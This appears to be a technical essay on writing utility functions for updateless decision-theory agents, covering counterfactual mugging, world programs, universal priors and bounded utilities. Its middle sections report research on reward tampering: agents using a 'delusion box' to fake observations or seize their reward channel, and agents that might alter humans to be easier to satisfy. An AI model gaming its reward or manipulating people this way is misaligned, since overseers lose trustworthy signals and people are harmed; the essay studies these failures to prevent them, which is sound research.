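# Specifying a utility function for an updateless agent, and how hard it is to define a goal about the material world

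## What updateless decision theory needs from its designer

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that may exist in several copies, may face accurate predictors of their behaviour, and may not know which of many possible universes they live in. Under most decision theories, an agent first updates its beliefs on what it has observed, then takes the action with the best expected result. A UDT agent skips the update and chooses the response that does best across all the universes it considered at the start, including those its observations seem to rule out. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and much of the later work on it comes from the same forum.

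Any theory that maximises expected utility needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Decision theorists usually take that function as given, but with UDT, writing it is a large job. An "outcome" for a UDT agent is the complete record of what happens in every universe on its list, and the designer may not know the physics of any of them. To specify the stock example of a simple material goal, making as many paperclips as possible, the designer has to write a mathematical function that rises with the number of paperclips in universes nobody has described. This looks so hard that one side of a 2012 exchange on LessWrong inferred that a dangerous goal must be very hard to make.

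### Inputs, outputs and world programs

Dai starts from the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and a bit string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y. Telling it to "run S" doesn't help, because the designer is still trying to write S.

Dai first considers what difference it makes in pure computation if S, on input X, returns Y rather than some other string Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine on input X will receive Y, and someone who knows the program can trace what follows. Dai calls these the computational consequences of Y. Y also has logical consequences. If another program calls S′, a routine with different code that always returns what S returns, the choice of Y also determines the output of S′. S′ can also be less closely related to S. It might return only the first bit of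 S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. This is how a prediction of the agent can depend on the agent's choice without any signal passing between them.

Updateless decision theory also treats the physical universe as a program. A *world program* is a program treated as a candidate description of a whole universe, in which the agent's own algorithm may run. John Conway's Game of Life is a small example. The program consists of a rule for switching cells on a grid and a starting pattern, and if some patch of the grid works as a computer that runs S, the agent lives in that universe. A world program's *execution history* is everything that happens when it runs, which in this example is every grid from the first onwards.

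The design then goes like this. The programmer gives S a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U. The argument of U is a whole vector of histories, E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a history of P1, E2 a history of P2, and so on down the list. On receiving X, the agent goes through the outputs it could return. For each output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over vectors of histories: how likely the programs are to run in those ways if S returns Y on input X. It then returns the Y that maximises

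Σ_E P_Y(E) · U(E)

P_Y is easy to misread. It does not express doubt about which universe is the real one. U counts what happens in all the listed programs, and P_Y covers only the agent's doubt about how those programs turn out, since it cannot run them all to the end. Doubt about which universe is real goes into U. If the designer's preferences about one universe do not depend on what happens in another, Dai points out, a probability distribution over the programs and a separate utility function for each of them are enough. In symbols,

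U(E) = w1·u1(E1) + w2·u2(E2) + …

and the weights w do the work that the probabilities of universes do in other theories. Some preferences do not fit that mould. Someone who wants a certain proof to exist in at least one universe, and gains nothing from its existing in a second, needs the general form.

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal note by McAllister from 2011, lists what the designer must supply before an updateless agent can run. The list consists of the set of inputs the agent might receive, the set of outputs it might produce, the set of histories each world program might have as far as the agent or its writers know, a utility function U, and a function M(X, Y, E). M returns the probabilities that Dai writes as P_Y, which must sum to one for each pair of input and output. McAllister adds that M doesn't need the full source code of the world programs, only enough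 knowledge of them to form these probabilities. U can be any function from vectors of histories to real numbers, so the formalism doesn't help the designer choose one.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first worked example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009. Omega, a very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads, so Omega is now asking for the $100.

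The world program takes the result of the toss as input and sets a variable, the agent's balance, to 100. In the heads run, it calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S returns "give $100". In the tails run, it calls Omega's prediction routine on S and adds 10,000 if that routine returns "give $100". The utility is the average of the two final balances. With a perfect predictor, the figures are as follows.

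| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So the updateless agent gives its money. An agent that updated on seeing heads would assign probability zero to the tails run, compare 0 with 100, and keep its money.

In Dai's calculation, the programmer writes the two halves into the utility function, and they remain halves after the agent sees heads. The input only determines which of S's outputs the agent is now choosing.

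The predictor need not be perfect either. Dai requires only that giving make a prediction of "give" more likely by a large enough margin. Let p be the chance that Omega predicts "give" if S gives, and q the chance that it does so if S refuses. Giving is then worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so giving is better when p exceeds q by more than one percentage point.

Dai's second example shows how an agent that never updates can still learn, in effect, from what it observes. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the world program draws them one by one, in an order that depends on the program's input. Before each draw it calls S on the history so far to get a probability of red, then scores the answer by the logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn. Before the first draw, the best answer is 1/2. S's answer to the history "one red" affects the score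 only in runs that begin with a red ball. In those runs four of the nine remaining balls are red, so 4/9 gives the best average score. A Bayesian who had updated on the first ball would give the same answer. The runs that begin with white still count at full weight, but this answer doesn't change their scores, so they don't affect which answer is best.

cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, states the point generally: universes in which the agent's copies know something different contribute only a constant term. In counterfactual mugging the tails run contributes no such constant, because it contains a routine whose result depends on what S does with "heads". That is the whole difference between the two examples, and it comes from the structure of the programs.

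### From single outputs to whole policies

The 2009 version, now known as UDT1 or UDT 1.0, chooses an output for the one input it has received. Dai noticed within months that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example. Somebody asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and asks it to choose again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. The agent knows the payments throughout. Pressing green twice is best, but on its second turn a UDT1 agent chooses according to what it expects of its other turn. If it thinks the probability r of red on that turn is above two thirds, red has the higher expected payment (5r against 10(1 − r)). The agent can therefore press red both times.

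Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent set its input aside at first. It considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs that it might be carrying out, that is, every policy, and computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where M now returns the probability of the histories given the whole policy. It finds the best policy f\* and only then looks at its input X and returns f\*(X). With the two buttons there are four policies to compare, and green–green wins.

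The drawback is the number of policies. Twenty possible inputs with two possible outputs each already allow more than a million, and Demski and colleagues consider it unfeasible to build a powerful agent that chooses all its responses in one computation. The repair also doesn't make the goal any easier to write, because U takes the same vectors of histories in both versions.

### Which universes, and how much each counts

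In the mugging example, the list of world programs has one entry, which runs twice. A real agent needs a much longer list. Dai suggests using the physicist Max Tegmark's level IV multiverse as the default. In this multiverse every mathematical structure also exists physically, so a universe consisting only of a Game of Life grid would be as real as this one. Dai's reasons are that nobody can rule out that Tegmark is right, and that people might have preferences about mathematical structures directly, in which case physical existence would not matter. The utility function would then have to range over all of mathematics, perhaps as a function on combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. The agent would "optimize" mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

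A list like that needs weights, and the usual candidate is the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior. If a universal computer runs a random string of bits as its program, the universal prior of any output is the chance that the computer produces it. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so a program of 100 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one of 110. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, so objects of low complexity get high weight under the universal prior. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low complexity, because a few lines of code print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

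UDT does not require the universal prior. In the 2010 restatement, the agent starts with a set of weights on universes and never changes them, and cousin_it adds in the comments that any prior will work. Dai, for example, sets the weights for heads and tails by hand, at one half each.

The best-known agent built on the universal prior is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, whose designer avoids most of the work that UDT's designer faces. At each step, AIXI takes all the programs that would have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, weights them by length as above, and picks the action that starts the plan with the highest expected total reward. If it played chess with a reward of one for each win, it would learn the rules and how its opponent plays from the incoming bits alone. Its designer would not have to define chess, or paperclips, but only build the device that delivers the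 reward. However, AIXI discards the programs that its data contradict, which is the updating that UDT leaves out. It also stands outside the world it predicts. *The Problem with AIXI*, another LessWrong post, objects that AIXI and its world can exchange only sensory bits and action bits, whereas a real agent is a physical object that its surroundings can alter in ways it never sees. In UDT, the world programs contain the agent's algorithm from the start.

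### What Dai left open

Dai named two major open problems. The first is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. For example, arithmetic determines the 10^100th digit of π, but nobody knows what it is. A UDT agent faces this uncertainty all the time. It may have the complete code of Omega's prediction routine and still have to guess what the routine returns. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that produces the probabilities P_Y, without specifying how, and called even the use of expected utility here a placeholder. The weights raise the same difficulty. JGWeissman, a commenter under the 2010 post, observed that people give heads and tails equal weight because they see no reason for the universal prior to favour either, and nobody has computed the prior.

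In 2018, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a related objection to functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. To compare two outputs, the agent must suppose that a mathematical function returns an output it does not in fact return. That supposition is mathematically false, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute probabilities under it, which they acknowledge as their main open question. The objection applies equally to P_Y, and it would remain even if the utility function were perfect.

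The second problem concerns the goal. The agent looks into P, finds where it calls S on input X, and chooses the output that best satisfies its preferences about how P runs. Dai claimed that this choice also serves the designer if those preferences are a "faithful translation" of the designer's preferences about the physical universe, but did not say how to make such a translation. For the level IV multiverse, it would mean turning vague human preferences into exact ones over the structures of mathematical objects.

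The worked examples make this requirement look easier than it is. The mugging program has a variable for the agent's balance, and the urn program has one for the score. Dai wrote both programs, so he could store the relevant quantity in a named variable and define U to read it. A program that simulated unfamiliar physics would have no variable for paperclips. Its history would be a very long sequence of states, and any paperclips would be patterns in those states that somebody would have to know how to recognise.

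Using human preferences as the goal adds a further obstacle, which a commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* described as a dilemma. The full statement of what people want exists only in the structure of human minds, and it is too big for people to state explicitly. Computers may come to have the power to act on such a statement, but programmers cannot enter it into them by hand. A paperclip goal has this problem to a lesser degree, since people can at least say roughly what a paperclip is.

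Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that, under strong assumptions, a UDT agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They left a believable treatment of logical uncertainty for future work. Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was not sure UDT was on the right track and that most of its problems were wide open.

One of the problems he listed there is that people seem to have *indexical* values, which are preferences about themselves in particular. For example, a man who learns that he has an exact copy across town may still want the better dinner to go to him. U cannot express this preference because its only input is a history, which records that one copy dines well and the other badly, but not which of them is "me". Dai does not consider this a solution to the puzzle of indexical values, only an assumption that they are absent. That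 assumption is acceptable to a designer who only wants paperclips, since it doesn't matter who makes them, but it may leave out part of what a designer cares about if they want the agent to inherit human preferences.

A designer who accepts all this and still wants to give a UDT agent a material goal has these choices to make:

1. What the goal is a function of. Dai's answer is execution histories, but the agent's inputs, a reward signal or the sentences of a formal theory are all possible arguments for U, and they lead to different behaviour.
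2. How much each universe counts, whether by the universal prior or by some other set of weights, given that no observation will ever correct them.
3. How the agent finds the places in a world program that depend on its decision. In Dai's examples the calls to S stand in plain sight. In a simulated physics S would be a pattern of matter, and predictions of S might look nothing like it. Versions of UDT that search for proofs approach this differently from the one with a mathematical intuition.
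4. What in a history counts as a paperclip when the designer does not know the physics.
5. Whether to describe the wanted thing at all. The designer could aim at something already mathematical, such as making a chosen string of bits more probable under the universal prior, or could point at a person or a procedure and define the goal as whatever that person or procedure would output.

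## Choosing what the goal is a function of

The domain of a utility function is the set of things it assigns numbers to, and a bad choice of domain can make a goal impossible to express. For instance, a function of camera images alone can't express the goal of making paperclips, because it must give the same value to any two universes that produce the same images, even if one is full of paperclips and the other has none.

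### Perceptions and rewards

A goal is easiest to define as a function of the agent's own record of what it has received. AIXI uses the simplest such function, a sum of rewards. A designer who wanted paperclips could put a counter at the end of a production line and send AIXI a reward of one for each paperclip that passes.

A reward of one is the same input whether the agent gets it by making a paperclip or by sticking a screwdriver in the paperclip counter. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models this kind of tampering with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that rewrites the agent's observations using a program the agent supplies, and asks which of four agents based on AIXI would use it.

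For the agent that maximises reward, let P be the probability it gives to such a box existing, and r̄ the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects without using one. Setting the box to report a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because even in a world with no box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

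P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the delusion box will switch to using it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box works. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent as sure as necessary, and they offer this as an argument, not a full proof. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

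Replacing the reward with an explicit goal doesn't help if the goal is still about observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations match a target, and gets more the sooner they match. If the target is a picture of a million paperclips, the delusion box can produce the picture faster than any factory could make the paperclips. Their prediction-seeking agent uses the box to replace its observations of the world with a sequence it can predict. Only their knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. This gives it a reason to investigate its real surroundings, but its utility doesn't depend on how many paperclips exist.

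*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function of the interaction history, which is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Because the history includes actions, a utility function can be written to ignore images that arrive after the agent has tampered with its camera. The designer still needs a systematic way to write such a function without listing every form of tampering in advance.

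### The agent's learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, splits the job into two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and the utility is then a function of what happens in the model. After a history h, the model is the program

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q)

where P(h | q) measures how well the program q accounts for the history and the prior ρ favours short programs. Write q0 for the winning program. It has internal states that the agent does not observe, and if z is one possible sequence of those states, the utility of the history is

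u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q0) · u_q0(h, z)

With a paperclip goal, u_q0 would count whatever in z fits the designer's description of a paperclip, and the sum would average over the agent's guesses about warehouses it cannot see into. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs, which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cannot see them, so he can judge how they are doing only from his mental model.

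His first worked example shows why such an agent would leave the delusion box alone. Three hidden on/off variables mostly run through a cycle of seven configurations, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it has to infer. It can overwrite both observations with any values, but it predicts that it would then miss the next disruption and guess the third variable less accurately, so it keeps watching. In his second example, where the agent has to predict a variable it can see, watching earns 0.875 per step in the long run and overwriting the sensor earns 0.5.

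Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. Both examples also reward the agent for guessing correctly, which makes information valuable at every step. He notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment would place no extra value on continued observation. It would also gain nothing from deluding itself, so the argument against reward-style self-delusion still seems to hold.

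The drawback of a model-based utility function is that the designer must write it before the model exists. Hibbard's designer supplies specifications, which might be text, images, recordings or mathematical descriptions, and an algorithm later matches them to structures in the learned model. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can skip the matching. Hibbard considers a model-based goal impossible in a completely unknown environment. He places the physical world between these two cases and takes the matching algorithm as given. If nothing in the model fits the specification, the agent fails or keeps searching.

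Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, agree that an agent with a utility function over states of the environment has no incentive to seize its reward signal, since the reward isn't part of what it maximises. They see the main drawback as having to specify that function by hand, especially if the agent represents states in a neural network that its designers cannot read. Their compromise keeps the reward but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function over states. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe afterwards match its beliefs about that utility function. Suppose a chess agent has no idea which positions win, and rewards of −1, 0 and 1 are possible. Its beliefs about utility assign a probability of one third to a reward of 1, but it knows that a sabotaged sensor would certainly report 1. Because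 these probabilities differ, the agent may not sabotage the sensor. Instead of writing one utility function, the designer has to supply a prior over many of them that fits the agent's predictions of reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that robustly.

A model-based goal also depends on the model being right. In a short explainer, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers that a bad model would cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for ordinary mistakes, which experience tends to correct, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts everything correctly and contains nothing the algorithm can match to "paperclip".

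Goals that refer to people bring back a form of the original problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) warns that an agent that learns its values from humans may change the humans to make them easier to satisfy. He proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the point of view of humans at another.

Hibbard's formula also doesn't fit UDT, because it conditions on the history h. His agent therefore updates, and would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. A UDT designer can borrow the idea of matching a description to a model, but would have to arrange the matching from the start for every world program on the list.

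### Execution histories and mathematical sentences

A function of execution histories can count paperclips anywhere in a universe, even if no copy of the agent ever perceives them. Suppose the agent could launch a probe that would make paperclips in a distant galaxy and never report back. An agent that maximises rewards has no reason to launch it, because its future inputs are the same either way. Dai's agent may have a reason, because the two choices lead to different histories, which can differ in utility. If U counts paperclips correctly, the agent also gains no utility by deluding itself, because a history in which it rewires its camera contains no extra paperclips.

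But these histories are odd things to have preferences about. A deterministic program that contains a deterministic agent has exactly one history. The others are in the domain only because the agent cannot yet rule them out. In the 2012 LessWrong exchange, Vladimir Nesov argued that what UDT calls a utility function is a component in the definition of something that is not a utility function. A chooser normally ranks several possible worlds and brings about one, whereas a UDT agent settles what is true of a fixed set of programs, and the alternatives it rejects turn out to have been mathematically inconsistent. Nesov found it unclear how to treat such alternatives as meaningful possibilities. He also pointed out that the meaning of U depends on Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition".

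Nesov was more attracted to a goal with no domain. The designer would define one fixed number, for instance by writing a program that computes it, and the agent would try to make that number large through its own influence on the computation. He said this worked only in toy examples and that he had no idea how to bring the physical world into it. He was answering the claim that UDT at least gives fairly clear guidance about the domain and implies that sensory inputs are the wrong one. He and that claim can both be right, since a paperclip still has to be defined somewhere and Dai's design defines it in U, but U alone doesn't determine what the agent will do.

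For the level IV multiverse, *Towards a New Decision Theory* defines utility over conjunctions of set-theoretic sentences instead of histories. Such sentences can express nearly all of mathematics, and they can also describe universes that no program could compute. A paperclip goal would rank statements such as "structure M has n parts that satisfy condition C", where C is a formula that defines what counts as a paperclip.

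Writing C looks at least as hard as finding paperclips in a history, since many mathematical structures have no time steps and nothing resembling matter. If every mathematical structure counts, the designer also can't simply add up the paperclips, because some structures contain infinitely many whatever the agent does. The designer therefore needs weights before "more" means anything. Nesov's difficulty also applies in full, because the truth of a mathematical sentence never changes.

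### Events in the agent's own beliefs

A finite conjunction of sentences leaves most of mathematics unmentioned, so Dai's last domain already consists of partial descriptions. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, builds a whole account of preference on partial descriptions. His target is a view he calls "reductive utility", which has three premises:

1. The agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, and a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
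2. The agent's preferences are a function from worlds to real numbers.
3. That function is computable. Given a world as an infinite string of bits and a margin of error, a program can work out the utility to within that margin and then halt.

Dai's U over execution histories fits the second premise closely, and fits the first if a history counts as a physical configuration.

Demski argues against the first premise by starting from the agent. An agent's beliefs are about whatever it can think about, and it infers both quarks and tables from experience, so there is no special reason to treat quarks as the basic objects. He uses a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which the basic objects are *events*, such as "the factory made paperclips today". Events combine through "and", "or" and "not", but the framework doesn't require them to be built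 from a set of complete worlds. It may always be possible to add more detail to an event.

The second premise then loses its domain. If utility is a function of quark configurations, the function itself must contain a detector for everything the agent cares about, such as beauty, consciousness or paperclips. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework the agent assigns a value V directly to each event. The values only have to fit together. For two events A and B that exclude each other,

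V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the agent assigns a 75% chance to the machine running all day, which it values at 1,000, and a 25% chance to a breakdown, which it values at 200. The value of the day as a whole must then be 800, which the agent can calculate without ever evaluating an entire universe.

The most technical argument concerns the third premise. An agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A world is a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a program could compute this utility to within 1. If every digit is zero, the program must halt after reading some finite number n of digits and print a number within 1 of −10. If the string instead has n zeros followed by a 1, the program reads the same n digits and prints the same answer, but the correct utility is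 10. So no such program exists. A computable utility function must be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial stretch of the world nearly fixes its value.

The paperclip goal "at least one paperclip exists at some time" has the same problem, because it has the same structure as the button example. The designer can avoid this by discounting, for instance by halving the value of a paperclip with each time step. If there is also a limit on how many paperclips can appear per step, the far future hardly matters and the sum is computable, provided that something can recognise the paperclips. But this goal favours early paperclips, which the designer may not have intended.

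Wyeth and Hutter impose continuity for a different reason. In their example, pressing a button for the first time at time t gives utility 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever gives nothing, so no policy is best. Demski's button does have best policies, since pressing it on any day gives the full 10. Some discontinuous goals are therefore usable, but with a continuous goal the designer doesn't have to check whether a best policy exists.

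Demski would keep the button goal but stop defining it as a function on worlds. The agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it revises as the days pass. Suppose it starts with probability 1/2 for never, 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two. The agent can compute all of these numbers, and it presses at once because it can see that pressing is worth 10.

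For harder cases he uses logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and is designed so that bettors cannot easily exploit those probabilities. He concedes that when delay has a real benefit, such an agent could put off the press forever while believing that it will eventually press.

### Kosoy's objections

In a review under the post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees that a goal about paperclips should not have to be a function of quantum fields, and that an agent with a goal defined that way has to change the goal's domain whenever its physics improves. But she thinks Jeffrey-Bolker only hints at a solution, and that a complete one would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change the propositions' values, and include a proof of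 something useful about the result. She also denies that solving the problem requires giving up utility functions, and cites her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as one that keeps them.

She asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions when the theory of agents with computable ones is still far from complete. She also gives a counterexample to Demski's proposal. Coin tosses determine the bits of a random program, and the button goes down on round n exactly if the program halts after n steps. This is easy to simulate by tossing the coins and running the program. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute. The function on worlds and the agent's expectations are therefore both uncomputable, so switching to events doesn't help in this case.

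The counterexample seems to refute any general claim that events make such goals tractable. It is especially awkward for UDT, because the universal prior is also based on a randomly chosen program. Demski can still use logical induction, though he concedes that it is fallible. In a later comment he explained that he had combined three points into one contrast, and that a utility function on worlds doesn't have to be computable. His argument about the domain therefore doesn't have to rely on the button example.

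Defining utility over events is attractive for a designer who wants paperclips, because "there are more paperclips" can itself be an event, without being defined in terms of physics. An updateless agent could also use events, by assigning a value to "my policy is f" for each policy f before it looks at any input. But something must then ensure that the agent's concept of a paperclip refers to actual paperclips, and neither the axioms nor logical induction ensures this.

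| Domain | Can it express "more paperclips exist"? | What the designer then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observations or rewards alone | No, only that signs of paperclips arrive | Sensors and a reward channel that the agent cannot take over |
| The agent's learned model | Yes, if the model contains something that fits the description | Some prior knowledge of the environment, and an algorithm that matches descriptions to the model |
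| Execution histories | Yes, including paperclips that no copy ever perceives | A way to recognise paperclips in every world program, weights for the programs, and a treatment of logical uncertainty |
| Sentences of a formal set theory | In principle, even for universes no program can compute | A formula for "paperclip", weights for structures, and probabilities for unproved sentences |
| Events in the agent's beliefs | Yes, if the agent has the concept | A language for events, a rule for revising their values, and a link from the agent's concept to real paperclips |

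## Weighting the possible universes

An updateless agent adds up the value of what happens in every universe it considers, so its designer has to decide how much each universe counts. This is easy in counterfactual mugging, because the coin has two sides and each gets a weight of one half. With infinitely many universes, the designer also has to make sure that the total is well defined. Vanessa Kosoy, then posting on LessWrong as Squark, worked out conditions for this in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015).

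### One integral over every universe

Kosoy represents a universe as an infinite sequence of bits. For example, one could encode a patch of the Game of Life by reading its cells in a fixed order at each time step, writing 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. Some mathematical structures are too large to encode this way, but Kosoy argues that the agent can safely ignore them because whatever it perceives in a finite time fits into a finite number of bits.

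The weights come from the universal prior, extended to infinite sequences under the name *Solomonoff measure*. It gives each set of sequences the chance that the output of a random program falls in that set. With ξ for the measure, the expected utility is

E(U) = ∫ U(x) dξ(x)

where the integral runs over all sequences x.

Since U and ξ are fixed, E(U) is one number. The agent cannot compute it, but the agent's decision helps determine it. So the agent estimates E(U) under each policy and picks the policy with the highest estimate. This comes close to the goal that attracted Nesov, a single number that the agent tries to make large. This approach is less general than Dai's form because it applies the same U to each universe separately and adds up the results.

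An agent could hardly do this calculation directly. In a sequel, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), Kosoy set out to show how discovering a theory of physics lets the agent use an approximation.

### Why the utility has to be bounded

The number of paperclips has no upper limit, which can ruin the integral. *Pascal's Mugging*, another LessWrong post, explains why using a notation for large numbers, where 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 means a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. The second number takes only one more character to write. If a program that makes 3^^3 paperclips has a weight of 2^−1,000, a program that makes 3^^^3 might have a weight of 2^−1,010, a reduction far too small to offset the extra paperclips.

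Peter de Blanc proved a theorem about this problem in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009). His agent exchanges actions and perceptions with an unknown environment, and its utility depends on the infinite sequence of perceptions. He assumes that the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a lower bound on this probability from the environment's description. He also assumes that for any number m, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a utility above m, whatever follows. The goal of seeing the highest possible number on a paperclip counter satisfies this last assumption. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use it to choose between policies.

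The proof finds infinitely many environments whose utility is larger than their improbability:

1. List all programs that take no input, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints before halting. B grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program k, construct an environment G(k) that agrees with everything the agent has perceived so far. It then runs program k, and if the program prints a number g, it shows the agent perceptions worth at least g. It ignores the agent's actions, so every policy gets this utility.
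3. A program can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each G(k). Let 1/r(j) be the smallest of these bounds among the first j environments. Then r is computable, so B(j) exceeds r(j) for infinitely many j.
4. For each such j, one of the first j environments has a utility of at least B(j) and a probability of at least 1/r(j). It contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many contributions of this size has no finite value.

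Gathering more data doesn't help, because the environments in step 2 agree with whatever the agent has seen.

De Blanc assumes that utility depends on perceptions, and he calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper. UDT doesn't make it, but *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* sketches a similar argument for utilities over universes. Some programs reproduce the past and then build a universe whose contents depend on a number m. Writing m takes about log₂ m bits, so such a program has weight of about 2^(−C)/m, where C is the same for every m. If universe number m contains m² paperclips, it contributes about 2^(−C) · m. These contributions grow with m, so their sum diverges.

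De Blanc mentions other solutions, such as considering fewer environments or using an uncomputable utility function. For example, utility could equal the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, and Kosoy assumes one. With a bounded function, the designer of a paperclip maximiser can't simply set utility equal to the number of paperclips, N. They could instead use N/(N + 10^12), which never exceeds 1. The first trillion paperclips would then be worth 1/2, and all later ones together could add at most another 1/2.

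A commenter doubted that a person's utility would be bounded in a universe where they could live forever. Kosoy replied that a bounded utility function can still give a bonus for eternal life. For example, T years of life could be worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), which is below 1 for any finite T, while living forever could be worth 2.

### Putting the button off forever

Bounding the utility function is not enough, as the *procrastination paradox* shows. Suppose a button is like Demski's, but is worth 1 if the agent ever presses it and 0 if it never does. At every moment the agent can reason that it loses nothing by waiting, since it can still press later. If it reasons like this every time, it never presses the button and ends up with 0, although no single decision looked like a mistake.

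Kosoy traces the paradox to the shape of the utility function. Let x_n be the history in which the agent presses the button only at time n, and x_∞ the history in which it never presses:

x_1 = 1000…, x_2 = 0100…, x_3 = 0010…, x_∞ = 0000…

Sequences converge to x if they agree with x on longer and longer opening stretches. Since x_n has n − 1 zeros before its 1, the histories x_n converge to x_∞. Their utility is always 1, but the utility of x_∞ is 0. Kosoy proposes to allow only utility functions that are *upper semicontinuous*. This means that whenever x_n converges to x,

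lim sup U(x_n) ≤ U(x)

where the left side is the limit of the utilities, or the largest value they keep coming back to if they have no limit. For the button, the condition says 1 ≤ 0, so it fails.

The condition rules out losses that appear only after an infinite delay. If delaying forever is worse than some value v, then delays beyond a certain finite length must already be worse than v. Wyeth and Hutter's button violates the condition because pressing it at time t is worth 1 − 1/t, but never pressing it is worth nothing. Kosoy claims that the condition resolves the procrastination paradox in the exact form Yudkowsky gave it in 2013, but leaves out the proof.

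Gains that appear only at infinity are still allowed. For example, longer and longer lives converge to eternal life, but their utilities approach 1 while eternal life has utility 2. The goal of never pressing the button is also allowed. Full continuity, which every computable utility function has, would rule out both.

The designer could repair the button goal with a discount. If the first press is worth 0.99^n at time n, the utilities approach 0 as n grows, which is also the value of never pressing. Each step of waiting then lowers the utility by 1%, so the agent presses at once. Making "never" worth 1 would also repair the goal, but it works less well because the agent would have no reason to press.

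The paperclip function N/(N + 10^12) fails too. A universe in which a trillion paperclips appear after time n is worth 1/2 however large n is, but as n grows, these universes converge to one with no paperclips, which is worth 0. The function passes if it uses the same discount and limit per step that made the sum of paperclips computable.

### The discount the agent really applies

The discount that effectively governs the agent's choices differs from the one in its utility function. Suppose a program of L bits prints the universe x. A slightly longer program can run that program, discard the first t bits of its output and print the rest. The extra length is roughly K(t), the Kolmogorov complexity of t. The later part of x therefore also appears in the integral as a separate universe, with a weight of about 2^−(L + K(t)). What happens at time t in x happens at the start of this other universe,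 where the discount has not yet reduced its value.

Kosoy concludes that the effective discount is a convolution of the written one with 2^−K(t). If the written discount is β^t, the effective discount is, up to constant factors,

D(t) ≈ Σ 2^−K(s) · β^(t−s), with s running from 0 to t

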